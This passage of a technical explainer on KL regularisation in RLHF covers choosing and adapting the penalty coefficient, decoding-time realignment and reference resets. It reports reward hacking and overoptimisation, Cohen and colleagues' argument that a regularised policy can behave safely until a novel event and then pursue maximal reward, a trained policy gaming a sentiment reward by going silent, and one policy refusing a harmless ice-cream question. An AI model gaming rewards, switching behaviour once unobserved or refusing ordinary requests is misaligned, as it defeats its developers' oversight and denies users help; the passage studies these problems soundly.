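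The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable way of behaving and gives simpler ones more prior weight. Each way of behaving has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the highest possible reward. If describing the change takes k extra bits, the variant has at least $2^{-k}$ times the original's weight. The data can't reduce this ratio, since the two have made the same predictions so far. The imitator therefore always gives some probability to the switch, and a policy that switches diverges from the imitator by at most about 0.69k nats. If k is 100, that is 69 nats over the policy's whole lifetime, however safely the trusted source behaved.

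More training data hardly helps. It can help only by including simple events that hadn't happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student and served as the reference policy. The reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the policy never learned anything, or it found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer restrained it. The team therefore built a strict KL budget into the policy's architecture.

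With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole chat, the policy playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the policy did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's chats above those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and above those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. When chats were longer but the total budget was the same, the policy was silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

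The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a policy using a modest budget to lock the reference into a simple pattern. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) of the human conversations in Mixtral's training data would look like this, but they didn't check. The policy also didn't wait for a new kind of event, and silence would be simple whatever the reward. As they acknowledge, a language model is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

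Some replacements for KL would be worse, such as a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, even when the reference policy is perfect.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted source gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, an even average gives it 0.01, and a policy could always take it at a divergence of 4.6 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives it 0, so a policy that takes it even once in a million tries has infinite divergence. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.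 If the true source is among the plausible models, a policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is never smaller than its divergence from the source, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models but hesitate to rely on that where a failure could be catastrophic.

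## Choosing a fixed coefficient

No theory gives the right β for a real reward model, because it depends on errors that the developer can't see. Developers instead train the policy at several values of β, judge the responses by something other than the training reward, and keep the value that does best.

Training reward can't be used to choose β, because with an ideal optimiser it only rises as β falls, so the smallest β always looks best. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, in which a summariser was trained with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. A weaker KL penalty earned more reward, but the summaries did worse when judged by a stronger language model.

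### Comparing runs at equal divergence

A run with a smaller β usually moves away from the reference faster, so comparing two runs at the same training step can favour either one, depending on the step. Suppose both follow the gold-reward curve with a = 1 and b = 0.3, which peaks at 106 nats. Early on, the run with the smaller β is at 53 nats with a gain of 2.95, and the other is at 10 nats with a gain of 2.07. Later, the first is at 400 nats with a gain of 2.03, and the second is at 53 nats with a gain of 2.95. The smaller β looks better at first and worse later, even though both runs follow the same curve. A checkpoint of the faster run taken between these two steps, near the 106-nat peak, would have beaten all four.

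It is better to plot judged quality against divergence, with a curve for each β and a point for each checkpoint. If the curves coincide, as they did for Gao and colleagues, choosing β mainly means choosing how far the policy moves from the reference. If one curve is higher, its β gives better policies at the same divergence.

The best checkpoint also depends on the test. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy for three passes over its prompts. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, rose throughout training. Its score on IFEval, which checks mechanically whether a response obeys an instruction, peaked around step 500. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at the end of the first pass, around step 950.

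Each β also needs several random seeds. Ziegler and colleagues found that the same β can lead to quite different divergences across runs, and choosing the β with the best single run exaggerates how good that β is. If ten values of β were equally good and each had one run, the best run would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean by luck alone.

### What the sweeps found

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different values of the KL coefficient β and asked contractors to rate their responses from 1 to 7. Policies trained at β = 0 and β = 2 both received low ratings. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, and the team used 0.02.

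The ratings show that β = 0 was a bad choice at InstructGPT's standard training length, which was 256,000 episodes whatever the coefficient. The policy with no penalty may have passed its best point before then, and an earlier checkpoint from the same run might have been no worse than the policy at 0.02. The ratings therefore don't settle whether the penalty does anything that early stopping wouldn't.

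Raising β may not restore skills that a model loses during fine-tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF had lowered their models' scores on reading-comprehension tests such as DROP and SQuAD, they tried coefficients up to 2 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked much better.

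Ivison and colleagues compared two reward models trained on the same preference data, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With the smaller one, the policy's average over 11 benchmarks dropped a lot as β shrank. With the larger one, performance dropped less, and the policy reached a higher average at a smaller β. After trying values from 0.01 to 0.05, they chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger. This fits the earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, and it means β needs retuning whenever the reward model changes.

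However, AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest β, where GSM8K accuracy had fallen considerably. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4 as its judge. A developer who tuned β on that benchmark alone would have been optimizing for something close to the training reward.

I think something other than overoptimisation explains most of the third sweep's shape, even though it looks like a clear case of an optimum in the middle.

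 Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, varied β for PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and scored the results with a second reward model:

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

The team attributes the low scores at small β to unstable training. This is plausible because the second reward model, though trained on different prompts, usually agreed with the first, so it would have given most overoptimised text high scores too. PPO was often unstable in the team's wider hyperparameter sweeps, where 37% of runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward.

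The peak at 0.2 is also less certain than it looks. The team took every other setting from its best PPO run, which used β = 0.2, so the comparison favours that value. Each score is an average over 400 responses. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8, as they did for an RLHF model elsewhere in the paper, the gap between 0.2 and 0.25 is less than two standard errors, even ignoring variation between seeds. The differences between scores from 0.25 to 0.4 are small enough to be noise.

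Mukobi and colleagues ran a separate sweep for their own method, SuperHF, which samples 16 responses to a prompt, fine-tunes on the one with the highest score, and penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π). They used five seeds for each β from 0 to 0.5 and measured the reward and how similar the policy's responses were to one another. In an example pair of runs, the policy with no penalty earned the highest reward but gave nearly the same response to every prompt, while the policy with β = 0.35 earned slightly less reward and gave responses almost as varied as the original model's. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one policy trained without the penalty replied that the question violated community standards.

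Starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of β that gave both high reward and varied responses. The exact choice of β may therefore matter less when the supervised model is good.

### Published coefficients

Published KL coefficients for training against a reward model differ by a factor of 100 or more. Liu, Guo and colleagues used 0.1 for summarisation, while *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used 0.001 in its PPO runs.

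| Work | β | Reward | Penalty and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 0.02 | Shifted so that human demonstrations average 0 | In the reward, on each token |
| Mukobi and colleagues, 2023, PPO | 0.2 | Whitening (rescaling to a standard spread) improved results | Fixed throughout training |
| Mukobi and colleagues, 2023, SuperHF | 0.23 | Used only to pick the best of 16 responses | In the loss, in the opposite direction |
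| Ivison and colleagues, 2024 | 0.05 or 0.0325 | Not normalised | In the reward, on each token |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.1 | Score from a T5-Large model | In the reward |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026 | 0.001 | Score from an open 8-billion-parameter model | Fixed, with responses of up to 256 tokens |

These β values can't be ranked from strict to loose. In SuperHF, the reward only selects the training example, so β doesn't weigh reward against divergence. For the others, strictness depends as much on the reward scale as on β. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate responses from 1 to 10 and rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1. A one-point difference in rating is then a reward difference of 0.22, which at β = 0.05 changes the optimal log-odds between two responses by 4.4. With an ordinary reward model, a reward difference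 of 1 predicts a 73% preference and, at the same β, changes the log-odds by 20.

Ivison and colleagues report that their PPO runs were quite robust to differences in the range of reward scores. They standardised the advantages within each batch, but this leaves the effective β unchanged because the penalty is already in the reward. The robustness probably has more to do with the length of the runs and the reward models they tried than with the objective.

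The total KL penalty also grows with response length. Ivison and colleagues allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens. At a divergence of 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.05, a response of that length would have a penalty of 2.6 reward points. In the PPO runs with β = 0.001, a full-length response of 256 tokens with the same divergence per token would have a penalty of only 0.013 points. Those runs lasted about 420 updates, and a weak penalty may do little harm if training ends before the policy has moved far.

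A published β is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for a project with the same reward model and code. Even then, a small change to the setup can change which β works well. Coste and colleagues, for example, could use a much smaller β after they switched to a cautious ensemble of reward models.

### Sweeping β without retraining

Full sweeps take a lot of compute. One PPO run by Ivison and colleagues with a 13-billion-parameter reward model took three days on 256 TPU chips, so testing three values of β with three seeds each would take 27 days on the same hardware.

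Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), the method that Liu, Guo and colleagues proposed, approximates other values of β from a single trained policy. It uses the formula for the optimal policy, in which the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising this ratio to the power λ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is what training at β/λ would have produced:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

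The formula no longer contains the reward, so a developer needs only the policy and the reference model. With the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), the odds of A are 9 to 1 at β = 0.455. Setting λ = 2 squares the odds to 81 to 1, which is correct for β = 0.227. Setting λ = 0.5 gives 3 to 1, the correct odds for β = 0.91.

Nobody can normalise this formula over all possible long responses, so DeRa applies it one token at a time. At each position, both models produce logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, and the next token comes from

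$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda h_{\pi} + (1-\lambda) h_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $h_{\pi}$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the policy and the reference. At λ = 0 this is the reference, and at λ = 1 it is the trained policy.

To test the method, the team trained a summariser at β = 0.1 and used DeRa to imitate policies trained at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained those policies separately. PaLM 2, a larger language model, compared summaries of 1,000 test posts. The win rates of the mixtures and the retrained policies largely agreed, and both showed that a β below 0.1 would have been better.

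DeRa can also suggest a larger β. Zephyr, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, scored almost as well on a chat benchmark at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1. A version retrained at β = 0.2 had a chat score of 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the supervised model's ability at mathematics.

### Where the approximation fails

Mixing one token at a time does not account for later tokens. In the earlier example, the policy starts with A 90% of the time, and after B it always writes C, which the reference writes after B one time in nine. Every response the policy writes is 1.8 times as likely as under the reference, so by the exact formula they all have the same reward, and halving β should leave the policy unchanged. DeRa with λ = 2 instead reduces B from 10% to 1.2%, because its calculation for the first token includes the policy's lower probability of B but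 not its higher probability of C after B.

The error tends to grow when λ is above 1, because the mixture then extrapolates beyond both models. In the summarisation experiment, the team also measured how often each model gave the better of two summaries a higher average log-probability. On this measure, the mixtures and the retrained policies differed more as λ rose, even though their win rates had agreed. The text can also become garbled at high λ. With Zephyr at λ = 10, a refusal to help make a fake credit card contained misspelled and run-together words.

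DeRa also assumes that the trained policy is optimal for its β, which a finite run rarely achieves. If training at β = 0.1 never sampled a strange response with an undeserved high score, the mixture can't reveal it, but a real run at β = 0.01 might. DeRa can therefore make a small β look safer than it is, so it is better for narrowing the range of β than for choosing the final value.

Generating text with DeRa takes about twice the time and memory because both models have to run. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this but performed worse in the team's tests. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to minimise its KL divergence from the mixed distribution at each token. The extra time and memory hardly matter for choosing β, because the developer can retrain at the chosen value and deploy that policy alone.

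### A tuning procedure

Suppose a developer has a new reward model, has scaled its rewards to a standard deviation of 1, and can afford nine full runs.

1. Fix the reward scale, the KL estimator and its placement before varying β. The algebra and the experiments on gradients both support this, since each of these choices changes what a given β does.

2. Set aside 256 prompts for measuring divergence and 500 for judging quality. Separate test prompts are necessary to detect overfitting, and Ouyang and colleagues went further by testing only on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. The numbers are custom, but sampling error limits how small they can be. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

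3. Train one policy at β = 0.1 and use DeRa to try values from about 0.03 to 0.3. The evidence for this shortcut comes from a few experiments with fairly small models. If quality is still improving at either end, widen the range.

4. Train at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 with three seeds each, counting the first run as one of the nine. There is good evidence that one seed is too few, but using three is a compromise with cost. Spacing the values by a factor of about three is also custom.

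5. Save a checkpoint every 50 steps and record the mean k1, the largest few percent of divergences, the response length and the proxy reward. The case for measuring divergence is strong, while the interval is a matter of convenience.

6. Have people judge the checkpoints, or a model that did not supply the reward model's training labels, and add tests of skills that the reward ignores. The AlpacaEval and GSM8K results support both parts. So do Mukobi and colleagues' results, in which PPO on an instruction-tuned model raised the score from the second reward model but lowered the ratings based on GPT-4's preferences. The judge should see each pair in random order. Lee and colleagues also checked that their results held after adjusting for length, because their trained policies wrote longer responses than the supervised model and raters may favour those.

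7. Stop a run when judged quality, or a skill that matters, has declined over several checkpoints by more than the noise. Looking for a decline follows from the overoptimisation experiments, but the number of checkpoints to wait is custom. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, checked a reward-model score on separate prompts every five steps and released the checkpoint from iteration 29. Such a check can catch overfitting to the training prompts, but not overoptimisation.

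8. Among checkpoints whose quality is too close to tell apart, choose the one with the lowest divergence. Suppose the best checkpoints average a 64% win rate at 45 nats for β = 0.03, and 63% at 15 nats for β = 0.1. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if the two sets of judgements are independent, so the developer should take β = 0.1. The retrained Zephyr model gives this rule some support, but it is mostly caution about errors that the judge may have missed. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final test on fresh prompts, because the best of many checkpoints usually owes part of its score to luck.

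## Adjusting the coefficient or the reference during training

Runs with the same β can end at quite different divergences, so Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Later methods adjust other things, such as the reward level at which training should stop increasing the reward, or the reference policy itself.

### Ziegler's controller

The controller takes a reading of the current divergence and computes its relative error, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2:

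$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

It then multiplies β by a number close to 1:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

If the target KL is 8 nats and the measured KL is 12, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per update. If the measured KL stays that high, β doubles after 35 updates. At 8.4 nats the relative error is 0.05, so β rises by 0.5% per update and takes 139 updates to double. When the KL is below the target, the same rule lowers β, which lets the policy move further from the reference.

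Training for the style tasks used two million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changes once per batch, 35 updates take up less than 2% of the run, so the controller can correct a starting value that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The controller makes runs with different seeds comparable, but it doesn't help with choosing the target. It would hold a policy at 100 nats whether the gold reward peaked at 41 nats or 403.

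### Lag and noise

β affects the divergence only after a delay. Raising it changes the best policy for the objective at once, but the policy needs many gradient steps to get there, and β keeps rising in the meantime.

In the Gaussian case the optimal divergence is proportional to 1/β², so going from 12 nats to 8 requires a β about 22% higher. At 2% per update, that takes ten updates. But if the policy needs 50 updates to respond, β will have risen by a factor of 2.7 by then, which lowers the optimal divergence to 1.7 nats. The policy overshoots the target, the controller starts lowering β, and the same delay causes an overshoot in the other direction, so the divergence oscillates around the target.

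The start of a run has the same problem. The policy begins as a copy of the reference, so the first measured KL is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to get near the target, β has fallen to 13% of its initial value by then, and little restrains the policy from overshooting. A smaller gain reduces the overshoot, but with a gain of 0.02 instead of 0.1, β changes by at most 0.4% per update and takes at least 174 updates to double. Starting β close to the right value also helps, and the developer can estimate that value from scored samples of the reference.

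KL estimates are also noisy. If single-response estimates have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the batch mean has a standard error of about 0.3 nats with 1,024 responses but 1.25 nats with 64. With a target of 8 nats, the controller clips errors larger than 1.6 nats, so in small batches noise often pushes the measured error past this limit, and the controller then responds only to its sign.

The clip is useful because it stops one outlier batch from changing β by more than 2%. But it introduces a bias when the readings are skewed. Suppose the measured divergence is 7 nats on nine batches out of ten and 17 on the tenth, so that the average equals the target of 8. Each low reading lowers β by 1.25%, but the high one raises it by only 2%, so β falls by 9% over the ten batches and the divergence drifts above the target. Averaging the readings before clipping would largely fix this. The k3 estimate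 is a bad choice for the readings because it can stay too low for a long time and then jump.

### When the penalty takes over

Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, trained a 125-million-parameter model using PPO with Ziegler's controller and without any KL control. With the controller, which started β at 0.05, the reward began to fall midway through training. They attribute the fall to the KL penalty, which grew until it dominated the reward because the policy had moved far from the original. Without KL control, the reward ended higher, but the KL divergence was much larger.

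The penalty can grow this fast because it is the product of β and the divergence, and the controller raises β when the divergence is already high. At β = 0.05 and 6 nats, the penalty is 0.3 reward points. If the divergence reaches 24 nats and β has risen to 0.2 in response, the penalty is 4.8 points, sixteen times as large. The policy can then improve its objective most easily by moving back towards the reference, even if that lowers its reward.

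This comparison used one seed and one small model. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller, so the controller can't be the whole cause, and PPO was more stable with their larger models. They plotted the proxy reward, which may well fall without the policy getting worse when an excessive divergence is reduced. Still, the run shows the controller's lag, since a controller that kept the policy near its target would never have needed such a large correction.

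The adaptive controller replaces one setting, β, with three (a target, a starting value and a gain), and other users have had to tune it too. De Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write in combinations of styles, such as negative and informal. They used adaptive control but still searched over initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4. They also discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because in their experience larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

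### Lagrange multipliers and schedules

Since β is the Lagrange multiplier of a KL budget Δ, the textbook way to adjust it is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \beta_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{KL}_t - \Delta)\}$$

where η is a step size. This is gradient descent on the dual function from the section on measurement, whose slope at β is Δ minus the divergence of the optimal policy for that β. If the policy were optimal at every step, β would settle at the value that matches the budget.

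This rule differs from Ziegler's mainly in adding to β instead of multiplying it. With η = 0.001, a reading 4 nats over budget adds 0.004 to β. That is a 20% rise if β is 0.02 and a 0.8% rise if β is 0.5, so η has to suit the size of β, which the developer may not know in advance. Ziegler's rule raises β by 2% in both cases. The additive rule can bring β to exactly zero, which is right when the budget is so large that it doesn't bind. Both rules accumulate past errors, so they overshoot when the policy responds slowly.

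Some multipliers in constrained RLHF constrain rewards rather than the divergence. In the standard method that *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, the multipliers enforce minimum levels of particular rewards, and β stays fixed throughout training.

A developer can set a schedule for β beforehand, for example dividing it by 2, then 3, then 4 at regular intervals. Because the schedule doesn't use feedback, it can't oscillate and isn't affected by noisy readings, but it also can't correct a run that goes off course.

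### Different coefficients for different tokens or prompts

A single β penalizes every nat of divergence equally at all token positions. Reinforcement learning changes the policy much at only a small fraction of positions, so one might want a weaker penalty where several tokens are plausible. One simple scheme would multiply each position's penalty by the probability of the reference policy's most likely token. The penalty would keep almost its full strength where that probability is 0.99 and fall to a fifth of it where the probability is 0.2.

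This scheme gives weaker protection at positions where the reference is uncertain. A token with a reference probability of one in a million normally incurs a penalty of up to 13.8β, but at these positions the scheme reduces that maximum to 2.8β. It does so even though the reference may be splitting its probability among several sensible words and assigning almost none to this token because it is wrong.

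Coefficients can also differ by prompt without anyone setting them. Suppose the reward is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, that is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope in p is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Setting the slope of the penalised objective to zero gives the usual exponential reweighting of correct answers, but with an effective coefficient of

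$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p)^{k-1}}$$

where p is the success rate of the optimal policy. For k = 8, this is 0.18β on a prompt with a 5% success rate and 16β on one with a 50% success rate. At 100% it is infinite, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, because there is nothing left to gain. With k = 1 it is β everywhere.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has nearly the opposite effect on easy prompts, where it makes the penalty weakest relative to the reward. The pass@k behaviour seems more sensible when the policy already answers a prompt well, because further optimization can only reduce the variety of its answers. The best reason to strengthen the penalty on a given prompt would be evidence that the reward is wrong there, but neither adjustment responds to such evidence.

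### Setting the limit where the proxy stops being useful

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) first find the proxy reward at which the true reward peaks, which they call the proxy point. They then train the policy to reach that proxy reward and stay there, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the reference.

With one reward model, this swaps the objective and the constraint:

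$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \theta$$

where θ is the proxy point. The multiplier ξ now belongs to the reward, and the optimal policy is the reference reweighted by $e^{\xi r}$. That is the same family of policies as before, with β = 1/ξ. For an ideal optimiser, a limit on the proxy reward and a limit on the divergence are therefore interchangeable. In practice a limit on reward may carry over better between training methods, since in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against divergence. It doesn't carry over to a new reward model, which has its own scale and its own errors.

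The experiments used GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two proxy rewards. One was METEOR, which measures word overlap between the model's reply and the reply a person gave. The other was a classifier's score for whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of language quality and diversity stood in for the true reward. When the team trained on either proxy alone, without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell.

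The best thresholds for the pair differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the proxies are correlated and training on one also raises the other. The team fitted a surface to the results of all these runs to estimate the joint thresholds, which worked better than the separate ones.

Two of the constrained methods beat ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights. One required both proxies to reach at least their thresholds, and the other, which held them at the thresholds, did slightly better by the end. The comparison was fair in compute, since the team spent ten runs finding the thresholds and ten tuning PPO's weights. When they trained for three times as long, the method that held the proxies at their thresholds was also more stable than PPO, whose weights suited only the original training length.

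The thresholds had to be quite accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off lower. When they were 10% too high, training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered.

These methods lag, as the KL controller does. Moskovitz and colleagues found the multipliers noisy, so they bounded each one with a smooth function. They also removed most of the momentum from the multipliers' optimiser, because otherwise a multiplier stayed high for too long after its constraint was met.

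*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reimplemented the method with a single learned reward model and attributed the same delay to tanh. Tanh is almost flat near its limits, so a multiplier close to 1 hardly moves when the variable underneath starts to fall. The variable has to fall from 2.65 to 0.55 to bring the multiplier from 0.99 down to 0.5. The reimplementation instead clipped the multipliers between −1 and 1, so that they could start falling at once.

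All of this requires some access to the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced how much they needed by using Nelder–Mead, a search method that adjusts the thresholds within one long run by occasionally checking the evaluation score. It did well with much less total training, but they caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting guesses may already have been reasonable. The evidence also comes from a small model and automatic metrics. Still, the general approach is sound because it bases the limit on a measurement of where the proxy fails, whereas a KL target is often just a round number.

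### Resetting the reference

As a policy approaches the optimum for its β, the KL penalty offsets any further gain in reward, and progress stops. A developer who wants to continue can lower β or move the reference. A reference reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, so the divergence returns to zero and training continues with β unchanged.

ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, periodically resets the reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the KL penalty towards a fixed reference can otherwise come to dominate the loss and slow the updates. The paper also shows that the training methods of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models do something similar, since each round measures log-ratios from the latest policy. Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO; ICLR 2025) resets the reference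 at regular intervals during direct preference optimisation.

For an ideal optimiser, a reset is just another way of lowering β, for the same reason that KLPO's rounds add up. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by the same factor again, so after i rounds

$$\pi_i \;\propto\; \pi_{i-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,i\,r/\beta}$$

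If each round finds the optimal policy for the same reward and uses it as the next round's reference, the policy after i rounds at coefficient β is the optimal policy for a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. For example, if response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's and the original reference gives each a probability of 0.5, one round at β = 0.455 raises A's probability to 0.9. Three rounds at β = 1.365 raise it to 0.68, 0.81 and then 0.9.

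The reference can also follow the policy gradually, with its log-probabilities moving a fraction α of the way towards the policy's after every update. If the policy is always optimal, each update adds αr/β to the reference's log-probabilities, up to a constant, so 1/α updates have the same effect as one full reset. At α = 0.005, a thousand updates are equivalent to five resets. Averaging the two models' weights is easier to implement but only approximates this.

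### The summarisation experiments

If resets only lowered β, there would be little reason to use them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann and colleagues, tested whether they do more. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preference labels and the final judgements. The team reset the reference every 200 gradient steps and tuned β separately for each approach, trying values from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets on the Pythia models. These are the percentages of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summary for the same post:

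| Model | Supervised only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets greatly improved three of the four models trained with GRPO but did not improve Qwen2.5 1.5B. They made little difference with DPO.

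For Pythia 1B, the team also tested whether a weaker penalty could replace the resets. No fixed β matched the resets on a plot of gold reward against divergence from the original model. In one comparison, a run at β = 0.3 with resets and a run at β = 0.06 without them had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, about when the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. The team also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gave both methods the same ideal optimum in every round. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

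Two policies with the same ideal optimum and about the same proxy reward differed in true reward. This is strong evidence that neither β nor the proxy reward fully describes where training ends up.

### Why resets might help

Ackermann and colleagues think the flatness of the optimum explains this. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that the true reward should change smoothly, so two nearly identical responses should be about equally good. If the proxy scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp optimum is more likely to produce such pairs, so the proxy is less accurate on its responses.

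Sharpness was measured as the largest drop in reward across 32 small random changes to the weights. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient's size jumped after each reset and then shrank, but it shrank substantially only once the reward had stopped rising. Sharpness fell with it, and so did the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's own responses, as judged by the gold model. Each new round therefore started from a policy on which the reward model was more accurate. This fits the finding that longer rounds worked better, although 400 steps per round took too much compute for routine use.

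The evidence that flatness affects the reward model's accuracy is suggestive but not conclusive. The gradient shrinks whenever training converges, so it would fall within each round even without such an effect. The proof assumes continuous responses and a Gaussian policy, and neither assumption holds for text. It also doesn't cover regions where the proxy is wrong but flat, a limitation noted in the paper.

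The KL estimator offers another possible explanation. The team used the standard penalty in TRL's GRPO code, which is k3 in the loss, and the equivalence between resets and a smaller β holds only for the exponential reweighting. As shown earlier, k3 in the loss is a very loose constraint on strange text when β is small. Suppose the reference writes a bizarre response once in a million tries, and consider how much extra reward the response needs before the optimal policy writes it 10% of the time:

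| | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One round at β = 0.06 | 0.70 points | 0.07 points |
| Five rounds at β = 0.3 | 0.70 points | 0.28 points |

With k1 in the reward, the two rows match. With k3 in the loss, the resets require four times as much undeserved reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference in each round, where the two penalties are almost the same. Several rounds with a large β therefore come closer to the intended constraint than one round with a small β. The schedule has the same weakness as the small fixed β because it ends with a small β and the original reference. This calculation treats a response as a single choice and may account for only part of the gap. Repeating the comparison with k1 in the reward would show how much of the advantage remains.

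The gains also didn't carry over fully to a second dataset. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Resets won 17.4% of comparisons with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, against 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty. For the 3-billion-parameter model they did worse, at 49.2% against 52.8%. The team ran the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new supervised model and reward model each time:

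| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |

Resetting the reference policy helped only in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. A safeguard against a poor reward model would ideally help most in the other runs, where the reward model was less accurate.

### Resets as a way to optimise better

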